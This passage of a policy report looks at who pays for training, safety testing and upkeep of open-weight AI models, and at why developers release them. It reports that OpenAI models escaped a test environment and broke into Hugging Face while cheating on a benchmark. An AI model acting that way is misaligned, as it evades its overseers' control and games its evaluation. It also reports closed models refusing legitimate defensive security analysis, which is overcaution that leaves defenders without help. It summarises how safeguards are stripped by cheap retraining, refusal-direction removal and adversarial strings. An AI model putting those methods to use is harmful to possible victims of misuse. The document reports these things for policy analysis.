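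If the members had pooled their budgets, they could have trained one larger model instead of three. They had never promised to do so, and according to NVIDIA's announcement, partners will go on developing their own models. This makes sense for each company, because having its own model attracts customers and investors. But open models are close to best-shot goods, whose value depends on the best one available, so users gain less from three mid-sized models than they might from one large one.

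The Coalition is best described as a single sponsor with partners. Without Nvidia, the other members would have no computing power for the shared model and no agreement on how to pay for it, whereas Nvidia would need to find other programming tests if Cursor left. The members have started to work together and share data, so the Coalition could still become a true consortium, but it is not yet evidence that AI companies will pay for each other's models.

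### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

Nvidia's support for open models owes a lot to Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company and ran it for 33 years. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November 2026 and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over while the board looked for a successor.

Two days later, Lambert wrote in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that Nvidia would very likely cut its funding for open models. He argued that they had been one of Huang's more ambitious personal bets, and that new leaders would focus on steadying the company and delivering chips to its customers. He also worried that open models would lose a powerful defender in Washington, where politicians might restrict them after a serious cyberattack.

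On 17 November the board ruled out Huang's return. Six days later it voted unanimously to reinstate him, saying senior American officials had helped convince it that he posed no security risk. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board's investigation continues. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super the following week.

Nvidia announced no cuts to open models while Huang was away, but his return meant that nobody could test Lambert's prediction. The Nemotron 4 announcement isn't strong evidence against it, since the work had begun long before Huang left. The cloud contracts would have outlasted a change of leader, but a new chief executive could have used the capacity for something else.

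The episode still shows how much depends on Nvidia, which pays for Nemotron, supplies the Coalition's computing power and provides half of Ai2's award. A decision to save money could have affected all three at once, although the company might have had to honour its promise to Ai2. SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium, required members to give two years' notice before leaving, but the Coalition's published terms don't give its members that protection.

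Corporate support can also appear suddenly. Amazon closed its AGI lab in July, and many observers assumed it had given up on building leading models, but in December it released the best American open model. Having several sponsors with different reasons for funding open models makes the supply more reliable, because they are less likely to stop at the same time. However, a fall in demand for AI computing would hurt both Amazon and Nvidia.

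### What Current AI and the Genesis Mission could pay for

The non-profit Current AI has $400 million in commitments, beginning with €100 million from the French government. Its other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and none of them expects a financial return. Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc.

The Genesis Mission Consortium, which supports the American government's Genesis Mission programme to speed up scientific research with AI, has much larger pledges. In October 2026, 11 partners promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed.

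| Pledge | Amount | Compared with a $2 billion yearly programme | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI, committed so far | Just over $400 million | A fifth of one year | Free public AI tools, especially for people whom commercial products serve poorly |
| Current AI, if it meets its target | $500 million a year for five years | A quarter of each year | The same, on a larger scale |
| Genesis Mission Consortium | $2.4 billion in tools and credits | More than one year at face value | Access to the partners' products for scientific research |

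Current AI's commitments would cover a $250 million training run for one frontier-scale model, but that would use up most of the money and leave too little for the research that leads up to it. Current AI also has different priorities. One of its examples is a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and needs an answer in a language that today's models handle badly. Current AI could help that farmer by adapting a free model that somebody else had paid to train, which would cost far less than training its own. A donor who spent $10 million on speech and text in neglected languages would add something that Nvidia and Amazon have little reason to fund.

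The Genesis credits have a large enough face value, but a consortium couldn't use them to hire a team or buy chips from another supplier. They also cost the companies less than their face value. If Nvidia met its $1 billion pledge with its own hardware at list price, that hardware would cost about $270 million to make, based on Nvidia's late-2025 margin. Computing time that Nvidia rents from others would cost it more. The companies also have a private reason to contribute, because researchers who learn to work with their products may later become paying customers.

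The scientific work is also spread over many small projects. More than a dozen federal agencies take part in the Genesis Mission. One government funding round offered $293 million and led to 278 initial awards, or about $1 million each if they shared the full amount. Such projects can benefit from existing models. The consortium has not announced a plan to train an open model.

Still, the pledges show that rivals will commit large sums to a shared project when they can contribute their own products. A consortium for open models could therefore ask Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies for chip time and other members for cash. The organisers would have to make sure that the chip time could be used for one large training run, because credits scattered across several suppliers, with different chips in different places, would be much less useful.

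Some advocates of public funding don't think it should try to match the leading companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, proposes a shared research institution with public, charitable and corporate money. He estimates, without giving a source, that a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in all, which agrees with the earlier estimate of $2 billion to $5 billion. He accepts that the institution would have less money than the largest developers, but argues that scarcity could lead it to ideas they overlook. The work at Ai2 and Marin fits this plan better than it fits a plan to train the strongest open model.

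### Whether talent is scarcer than money

This record can be used to test Dylan Patel's objection that talent is scarcer than money. Patel says the best people mainly work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He considers Moonshot's researchers about as skilled as those at the leading American companies, but says they have far fewer chips.

The projects in the first table give this argument some support. BLOOM and Apertus both scored lower on MMLU than company models trained with about the same compute or less. Their choices of languages and data explain part of the gap, but experienced teams also know many small ways to get more from a training run. Nemotron is a better test because money was not the main obstacle. Nvidia had more than 500 technical staff on the project and no shortage of chips, yet Nemotron 3 Ultra scored far below Chinese models and older closed ones. In November,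 Lambert thought Nemotron had strong people and the right ambition but had not yet delivered.

Amazon's Ergo, however, suggests that a company outside Patel's list can build a strong open model quite quickly if it has enough money and experience. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon had assembled Ergo's team only 11 months before the release. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's best open model, on Amazon's private software tasks, although Kimi won on most of the public tests. Amazon had trained its own Nova models for years and could draw on their staff and tools, but Nova was never among the leaders.

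Computing power was the more obvious limit at OLMo and Marin. Their small teams produced models that compete with others of the same size, using about one-eightieth of 10^26 operations. More researchers would not have brought them much closer to the frontier without many more chips. Patel's argument applies mainly to organisations that can already afford those chips, and no public project can yet.

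A frontier-scale consortium could afford good salaries. Staff made up 23% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025. The same share of a $2 billion budget would pay for 460 people at an average cost of $1 million each, nearly as many as the technical staff on Nemotron. The hardest people to hire would be the few who have already led a frontier training run, because their employers can offer shares that may be worth far more than a salary. A consortium could offer freedom to publish, which appeals to some researchers but is not always enough to keep them. Lambert, who helped build OLMo at Ai2 and has campaigned for more American open models, left the institute in 2026.

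## Who pays for the safety testing and upkeep of open models

A consortium's $2 billion a year would have to cover safety work as well as chips and researchers. Some of that safety work continues for as long as people use the weights, which may be long after the developer has moved on to another model. Most of the people this work protects never pay the developer.

### Five tasks

Before release, the developer needs to find out what the model could help someone do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes tests for abilities that threaten public safety, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

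*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of safety testing. Automated tests give the model questions or multi-step tasks and are cheap to repeat. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. A human uplift trial compares the results of a group with access to the model with those of a group without it. The paper calls the field's methods immature, partly because developers often reveal little about how they ran their tests.

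An open model also needs testing for what it could do after someone alters it. OpenAI ran such tests before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the copies still fell short of the level OpenAI treats as high-risk.

The second task is to build safeguards that survive modification. A company that hosts its model can filter requests and close accounts, but anyone with the weights can switch off the filters and retrain the model. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with text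 about biological threats. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, and the filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, which would be at most $2.5 million on a $250 million run. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

After release, somebody has to watch for altered copies, like those of Ergo, test the worrying ones and ask websites to remove them. Somebody also has to reproduce reported faults, find fixes and warn users.

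The last task is to replace faulty versions. Since the developer can't recall the weights, it can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch. Each user has to install the new version and check that their applications still work. Attackers can keep using the old one.

| Task | Who benefits | Who bears the cost now | Why an open developer gains less than a hosting one |
|---|---|---|---|
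| Testing for dangerous abilities | The public, governments and users | The developer before release; state institutes and academics afterwards | It has to test altered versions too |
| Safeguards that survive modification | Possible victims of misuse | The developer | Determined users can still remove some of them |
| Watching altered copies | Possible victims, and websites that don't want to host such copies | Mostly websites and outside researchers | It can't switch off the copies it finds |
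| Answering reported faults | Everyone who runs the model | The developer, hosts and users' own engineers | Many of the people it helps pay nothing |
| Replacing faulty versions | Users and the people they serve | The developer for the new version; each user for installing it | One update doesn't reach every copy |

### Why an open developer gets less back

Let H be the harm that a safeguard would prevent if nobody could remove it, and k the share of that harm it still prevents when people can. Let b be the share of the harm that would fall on the developer through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. The safeguard is then worth this much to the developer:

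b × k × H

Suppose that a $10 million safeguard could prevent up to $100 million of harm. If a company hosts its own model, the safeguard might prevent all of that harm, and the company might otherwise have borne 20% of it. The company would save $20 million, so it would build the safeguard. If a company releases its model openly, the safeguard might prevent only 30% of the harm, and the company might otherwise have borne 10% of that portion. It would save only $3 million, so it would leave the safeguard out, even though society as a whole would avoid $30 million of harm for $10 million. These numbers are invented, but any real case with the same pattern would be a good use of outside money.

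An open developer's b is lower than a closed developer's because victims may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine, and because whoever altered the model shares the blame. The gap is narrower for a company such as Amazon or Moonshot, which also hosts its open model and could lose customers. A consortium that only released weights would have less reason than those companies to pay for safety work, unless its members insisted on it.

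### Which tasks are weakest-link goods

An attacker can choose the least protected of several equally capable models, so a shared fund for safeguards should spend its money on that model. But the model's developer could refuse the help, and a developer that expected it would have a reason to neglect its own safeguards.

One group can design a good set of safety tests for every developer to use, which makes the tests themselves close to a best-shot good. But the tests have to be run on each model separately, because a thorough test of Mistral Large 4 reveals little about Kimi K3. The public's knowledge of the worst that open models can do is therefore limited by the least-tested of the capable ones.

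Monitoring altered copies of a model is partly a weakest-link task, because removing a copy from one website achieves little if another still hosts it. Finding the copies is different, since every additional watcher helps. Fault reports are closer to an ordinary public good, since a fix for one model protects its users whatever other developers do. Installing a corrected version mostly protects the user who installs it, unless the fault would let an attacker take over that user's system and use it against others.

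The weakest-link problem applies mainly to highly capable models, because a less capable model adds little danger even without safeguards. If six open models a year were capable enough to need thorough testing, and testing cost $10 million per model, the total would be $60 million a year. The cost per model is only a guess, but a single government could afford that total.

### What open developers do now

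Some developers have published policies that set out which abilities would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such companies in December 2025. Amazon and Nvidia were on the list, but Mistral and the Chinese developers were not. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised to publish a policy. EU law now requires companies that offer the largest models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks, even when the weights are free.

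On 6 October 2026, Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on its own servers, but it withheld the weights until the end of the month. Mistral says that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were meanwhile testing a version with less moderation and expanded hacking abilities. That version is a sensible substitute for what an attacker might make from the weights. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, so the earliest testers saw a different version from the one people can now download.

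Mistral also measured how often models refused harmful requests about hacking, using three public sets of test questions. Large 4 refused 97%, up from 95% for the preview. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's much smaller Gemma 4 84%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. Mistral says its 97% is the highest rate it has measured among open models. It has an obvious interest in outscoring its competitors, but others can repeat the test because the questions and the weights are public. The bigger limitation is that the test covers only unaltered models, and the people most likely to cause serious harm are also likely to alter them.

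Amazon has a more formal procedure, the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which commits it to test whether its most capable models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or automated AI research. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), written by eight Amazon employees, applies this procedure to a model that Amazon hosts. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it also uses outside testers, including specialised firms and academics for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Nova result can't substitute for a test of Ergo, because Amazon can filter what people ask Nova and can withdraw it. The comparison table in Amazon's announcement of Ergo covers coding, science and professional work but not safety.

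Nvidia has mainly contributed material that others can reuse. When it launched the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it released a dataset for testing the safety of AI agents. It had tested an earlier model, Nemotron-4 340B, with its own automated scanner, a set of harmful requests and human red-teamers. Judging by its poor scores on difficult coding tasks, Nemotron 3 Ultra would be less useful to a skilled attacker than Kimi or GLM, although coding scores are no substitute for a test of dangerous abilities.

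Governments have run the most independent tests of Chinese models. They don't need the developer's permission because anyone can download the weights. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek and American models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

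Britain's AI Security Institute has concentrated on how well open models can hack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the Institute found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. The Institute relied mainly on 70 short tasks and regards its few longer simulated attacks as weaker evidence. These tests measure the models' capabilities, not how well their safeguards work.

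| Model | Testing | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Company policy requires tests for three kinds of dangerous ability | Amazon, which uses outside specialists for some frontier models |
| Nemotron | Company policy covers frontier risks; Nvidia also publishes safety data | Nvidia |
| Mistral Large 4 | Red-teaming before the weights were public; refusal of harmful hacking requests | Security firms, partners and state authorities; Mistral for refusals |
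| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Refusal of harmful hacking requests | Mistral, a competitor |
| Leading open models as a group | Hacking ability | Britain's AI Security Institute |

### What safety funders spend

Public bodies and donors pay for some of the work that developers leave undone. The table converts pounds at $1.33. The amounts cover different periods, and some of the money overlaps.

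| Funder | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year in 2025 ($88 million) | Testing frontier models, and research |
| Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 ($36 million) | Research on keeping AI systems under human control |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year | Testing models and developing standards |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million since 2023 | Research on tests and safeguards |
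| ROOST | $27 million over four years from 2025 | Free tools for online safety |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | About $40 million offered in a 2025 call for proposals | Technical safety research |

The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, whose other backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Individual donors such as Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn have also contributed to the fund. These companies compete with each other, but they have shared the cost of research when each one's part was a few million dollars.

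ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with money from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several foundations. It builds tools that help online services find harmful content, including images of child abuse. Companies that host open models could use some of these tools to screen users' requests, but people who run a model on their own machines could leave them out.

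The amounts in the table total about $211 million, roughly a tenth of the $2 billion programme's budget for one year. Anthropic spent that much on research and development about every four days in the first half of 2026. Only the British institute and CAISI regularly test particular models, and their combined $98 million a year also has to cover closed models, standards and other research. Only a small part of the total therefore pays for testing any given open model.

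Private donors have favoured research over routine testing for a good reason. A better testing method can help with every later model, whereas a report on one model may be out of date within months. But if every donor reasons this way, the field will have good tests and too few people to run them.

### What the Open Secure AI Alliance covers

The largest new group working on open models and security, the Open Secure AI Alliance, focuses mostly on shared tools. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 with 37 organisations, according to noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance*. The list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to about 120 and includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Reflection AI. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). None of the leading Chinese model developers is on the list,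 so the Alliance lacks the companies behind most of the strongest open models.

Members contribute software and expertise. HPE is working on a way to verify the identity of AI agents, and Microsoft offers a system of agents that finds security flaws and proves they are real. Hugging Face has contributed a file format that stores model weights without allowing hidden code to run. Nvidia supplied a toolkit called NOOA, which, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), makes agents easier to test and audit. Most of these tools protect the systems around a model. They could keep a bank's AI agent out of the wrong database, for example, but would not stop a criminal from altering the model.

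The launch statement gives no budget. It calls on companies and governments to invest in shared datasets, tests and attack simulators, which suggests that the founders expect others to pay for at least some of them. The Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia but doesn't by itself provide funding.

Its most useful idea for model upkeep may be the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the proposal, under which organisations would confidentially report AI accidents and near misses. The exchange would warn anyone affected and turn repeated failures into tests and security rules that everyone could use. An investigation could cover the model, its safeguards, the computers it ran on and the people in charge.

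SAFE would face its own free-rider problem. A company that reports a near miss risks embarrassment and legal trouble while everyone else learns from it, so each member would prefer to read others' reports without filing its own. Confidentiality lowers the risk to the company, but limiting the full findings to members who report incidents would probably do more to encourage reporting. This would give members a benefit without making the model itself less open.

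Other users are also starting to share upkeep. Linux Foundation (2026) reports that seven large financial institutions plan to work together to fix security flaws in the open-source packages that regulated industries depend on. This effort concerns ordinary software, as does the $12.5 million that Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March. But competing institutions might also agree to test a shared model, since a failure would hurt all of them.

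### What outside researchers give back

Research on open models can offset part of the cost of their safety work, because outsiders can study them without asking the developer. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked more than half the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Companies with closed models therefore learned about a weakness from research on open ones.

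Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because the records looked like hacking. It ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and, according to NVIDIA, went through more than 17,000 actions from the attack. Mistral reports that its Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then repairing a software flaw, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. NVIDIA and Mistral sell or support open models and chose examples that suit them, but the need they describe is real.

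The same research can help attackers. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern in the models' internal activity. The finding helped explain how safety training works, but it also gave people a cheap way to remove refusal, and many of the altered models now online were made this way.

Outside research saves the developer less than it is worth to everyone. If 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their year on a model, at $200,000 for a full year, they would give the developer $4 million of work. But competitors can use their published results too, and the researchers study what interests them, which may leave out dull but necessary checks. Z.ai earned nothing directly when GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face. Outside research also works best on fully open models, because researchers who can see the training data can trace the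 source of a dangerous ability. A consortium that wanted this help should set aside money for grants and computing time, and release the data where it safely can.

### Five ways to pay

The consortium could reserve a fixed share of its dues for safety. Five percent of its $2 billion would be $100 million a year, more than the whole budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, and each of the fifty firms would pay $2 million of that. The Human Genome Project's American funders similarly reserved 3% to 5% of their budgets for studying its ethical, legal and social effects. A fixed share is harder to cut when training runs over budget, but non-members would pay nothing, including the developer with the weakest safeguards.

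Members could also bias the results, because they want a useful model on time and a bad result could delay it. The consortium could reduce that risk by giving the testing money to a separate board that chooses the testers and publishes what they find. The board's funding would need to be guaranteed for several years, so that members couldn't cut it in response to an unfavorable report.

A government that grants a developer computing time could require it to reserve some of that time for safety testing and to let outside experts examine the model before release. On the Jupiter supercomputer, 5% of the computing for a 10^26-operation training run would take about ten days. The requirement would be easy to enforce because the government can withhold the next grant. But it wouldn't apply to developers that buy or rent their own chips, including Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and Moonshot. For now, it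 would mostly cover models such as Apertus, which are too far behind the frontier to be the main concern. The government might also be lenient with a national model it had paid for, so the testers should report to a different department or another country.

A levy on companies that host open models could help pay for safety testing and upkeep. Hosts earn money from models they didn't train, and they are easier to find than most users. A 30% licence fee would fund the $2 billion programme if hosting revenue were $6.7 billion. A 1% levy on the same revenue would raise $67 million a year. Britain has charged gambling companies a similar levy since April 2025, at 0.1% to 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. It replaced voluntary donations and should raise about £100 million a year for research, prevention and treatment.

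A hosting levy wouldn't cover companies that run models for their own use, or hosts in countries that didn't adopt it. A levy on open models alone would also push some customers towards closed ones, so it would be fairer to charge hosts of both. If a public body collected the money and chose the testers, hosts would have little influence over the results, far less than if each could hire its own testers.

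Taxpayers can fund a state institute that tests every capable model, whether or not its developer wants to pay. This is the best answer to the weakest-link problem, because the institute can download and test even a neglected open model. But it can't repair the model's safeguards, and it can test before release only if the developer cooperates, as Mistral did. Developers avoid paying, and so do other countries, which can read Britain's reports for free. The European Union has its own modest budget for this work, including a contract worth about €9 million for outside help with testing.

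Governments have their own biases. The American government competes with China and wants American companies to succeed, so CAISI's finding about DeepSeek would be more convincing if an institute in a third country replicated it, which open weights make possible. A government may also keep quiet about a model's hacking ability if it hopes to use it. An agreement among several countries to share the work and publish their methods would ease both problems and divide the cost.

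A developer that had to pay for the harm its model caused would have a reason to test it. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules make software companies liable for injuries, damaged property and lost data caused by their defective products, even without proof of negligence. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. They might therefore not cover a charity that released a model, but they would cover a company that built the same model into a product it sold. Somebody who substantially alters a product can also become liable for it, but people who strip a model's safeguards are often anonymous.

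Liability works poorly when the harm could exceed what the developer owns. Suppose a startup with $500 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the startup can lose only $500 million, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, because the insurer would owe damages that the startup couldn't pay and would want to see good tests before setting a price.

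Competing companies can share a risk too large for one insurer, as American nuclear plant operators do. Each site must carry $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to a total of more than $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safeguards. But nuclear plants need a licence to operate, whereas a developer abroad can publish weights without joining any pool. Insurers would want accurate safety tests because they would pay for accidents, but only up to the limit of their cover, and a developer free to choose its insurer could look for the least demanding one. Insurers would also need to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened, and might charge so much that only the largest companies could afford to release an open model.

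## How free-riding affects what is released, when and on what terms

After training and testing a model, a developer must decide whether and when to publish the weights and whom to charge. If it publishes them, competitors can use its work without paying. Two formal models describe when this free-riding leads a developer to withhold the weights, and the release decisions of 2026 provide a rough test of both.

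### When a rival can reuse the developer's work

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical market with three companies and two periods. A developer offers a model, and a deployer adapts it into a product such as a coding assistant. In the second period, a rival developer offers another model, and the deployer can switch.

The first developer chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, which can mean anything from good documentation to downloadable weights. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But some of what the developer publishes, such as tools and settings, also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. Meanwhile the deployer gains experience with the first model that it would lose by switching. It stays with the first developer if

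k × Q ≥ η

Q is how much the deployer used the model in the first period, and k is how much each unit of use reduces the later cost of adapting the same model. The developer's first-period openness, η, reduces the cost of adapting the rival's model in the same way.

That leaves the developer with three strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, the developer opens fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. In Defend, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that the deployer stays. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, so that the deployer gains enough experience to stay even though the developer publishes a lot. The table applies the formulas from the November 2026 version to one of its numerical examples, in which each unit of use earns the deployer 5 before fees.

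| k | Best strategy | First fee | Openness, as a share of the maximum | Deployer's use, first period | Supplier in second period | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 100% | 3.1 | Rival | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 22% | 1.7 | First developer | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 86% | 5.1 | First developer | 9.0 |

The threat of free reuse leads to a mostly closed model only in the middle row. In the first row, keeping the deployer would cost more than it is worth, so the developer has no reason to hold anything back.

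A law that required full openness could backfire in the third case. The developer would lose the deployer anyway, so it would raise its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer would do less adaptation at first. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. In this example, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value their analysis allows. When k is 0.25, the same law would raise total welfare by about 6%.

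Subsidies for using a model can backfire too. In another of their examples, the government pays 0.5 per unit of use, and for a narrow range of k the developer responds by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The deployer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, more than double what it paid before. This matters for the proposal that governments pay for running open models. However, the developer can raise its fee only because nobody else sells access to its model. If several companies host the same weights, they can undercut one another.

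The analysis also assumes that the competing models already exist and are about equally capable. It can help explain why a developer opens a model, but it doesn't address whether anyone would pay to build one.

### When a regulator rewards openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds a regulator. A developer chooses how open to make its model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a specialist company adapts it. The two bargain over the revenue. A more open developer gives up some of that revenue but gains reputation and leaves more of the hosting costs to others. If the model is less open than the regulator's threshold, the developer pays a penalty, which could be the cost of rules that exempt open models.

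The developer meets the threshold only if the penalty is at least

T × [(s − r − h) × V + A]

T is the threshold, s is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, r is its reputational gain from openness per unit of revenue, and h is its hosting cost per unit of revenue. V is the revenue from the adapted model, and A is the original model's ability, measured on the same scale. If the threshold is 0.5, the developer's share is 50%, its reputational gain is 15%, hosting costs 1%, and adaptation improves the model only slightly, so that V and A are about equal, the penalty must be about 67% of revenue.

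The required penalty rises with the model's ability, which fits companies' tendency to open weaker models and sell their best. But this result depends partly on the assumption that documenting a model and managing its risks costs more for more capable models. Without that cost, the penalty in the example would be only 17% of revenue. Qiu and colleagues also leave out harm to the public and competition between developers.

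EU law denies its open-source exemptions to models that developers charge for. Amazon, Moonshot and Z.ai attached commercial conditions to their strongest open models anyway. They may value those exemptions less than control over large hosts, particularly since developers of the largest models have safety duties in Europe whether or not the models are free.

### What developers released in 2026

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then kept its next model, Muse Spark, closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised at the April launch that the Muse family would include new open models. Llama had received a middling response, and critics had alleged that benchmark answers got into Llama 4's training data. Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake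 in the data company Scale AI, according to *Life After Llama*.

By August Meta was planning to open a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. It released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training and found that it met the company's release thresholds. The licence lets many developers use the model free but limits commercial use.

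Safety is therefore a poor explanation for Meta's decision in April, since six months later it opened a newer version that should have been at least as risky. Revenue is a better one, because Meta had spent heavily and had a new product line to establish. Judging by the licence, Meta still seems worried about other companies profiting from its work. Regulation probably mattered less, because Zuckerberg had promised open models months before an American review of new models apparently excluded open ones in August.

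Chinese developers often sell access before they publish the weights. Z.ai gave subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published its weights three days later under the permissive MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). For GLM-5.3, in August, it planned to wait about two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model first. Z.ai said the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

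The longer wait fits that explanation. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai sold subscriptions to the model from the first day, at $18 to $168 a month. Moonshot's customers could likewise use Kimi K3 eleven days before the company released the weights. A two-week delay could therefore be for either safety or sales. Evidence of a safety motive would have been much stronger if Z.ai had postponed the weights because of something its testers found.

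Z.ai also tightened its terms. Many Chinese developers had adopted permissive licences in 2025 after DeepSeek did so, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has the MIT licence, while the full model's licence sets a condition for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, which depends on a review whose scope Z.ai decides. Limiting this condition to large companies suggests that Z.ai is mainly concerned about free-riding by the biggest hosts.

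Free-riding between developers is harder to stop. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last stage of training Inkling. Thinking Machines then published Inkling's weights. It can afford to let others reuse them because it sells a service for customising models.

| Developer | Decision | Explanation that fits best |
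|---|---|---|
| Meta, April | Kept Muse Spark closed | Revenue |
| Meta, October | Published Muse Spark 1.2 with limits on commercial use | Wide use, with some protection against free-riding |
| Moonshot, July | Sold Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing it | Revenue |
| Z.ai, August | Planned a two-week wait for GLM-5.3's weights | Safety and revenue fit about equally well |
| Alibaba and Google | Publish open models but sell closed ones | Revenue |
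| Thinking Machines, July | Published Inkling's full weights | Sales of customisation |

Brand and Lambert say that Alibaba uses its open models to attract buyers for its closed ones. Qiu and colleagues' model predicts something similar, because giving away a small model loses a company little revenue and can bring in customers for a better one.

### Benefits and harms that the developer ignores

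A developer that considers only its own gain can publish too little or too much. Let P be its gain from publishing the weights instead of only selling access, which is often negative. Let B be the extra benefit to everyone else, and H the extra harm to third parties, such as people whose data attackers steal. The developer publishes when P is above zero, but publishing is good for society only when

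P + B − H > 0

The following examples use invented figures in millions of dollars.

| | P | B | H | Developer's choice | Society's gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful model with limited risk | −50 | 400 | 100 | Keeps it closed | 250 |
| Risky model whose free use helps the developer's main business | 20 | 100 | 300 | Publishes | −180 |

In the first case, a grant of slightly more than $50 million would lead the developer to publish, and society would gain. A general subsidy for open models would also reward the developer in the second case, where publishing does more harm than good. Public money for open models should therefore depend on a safety test.

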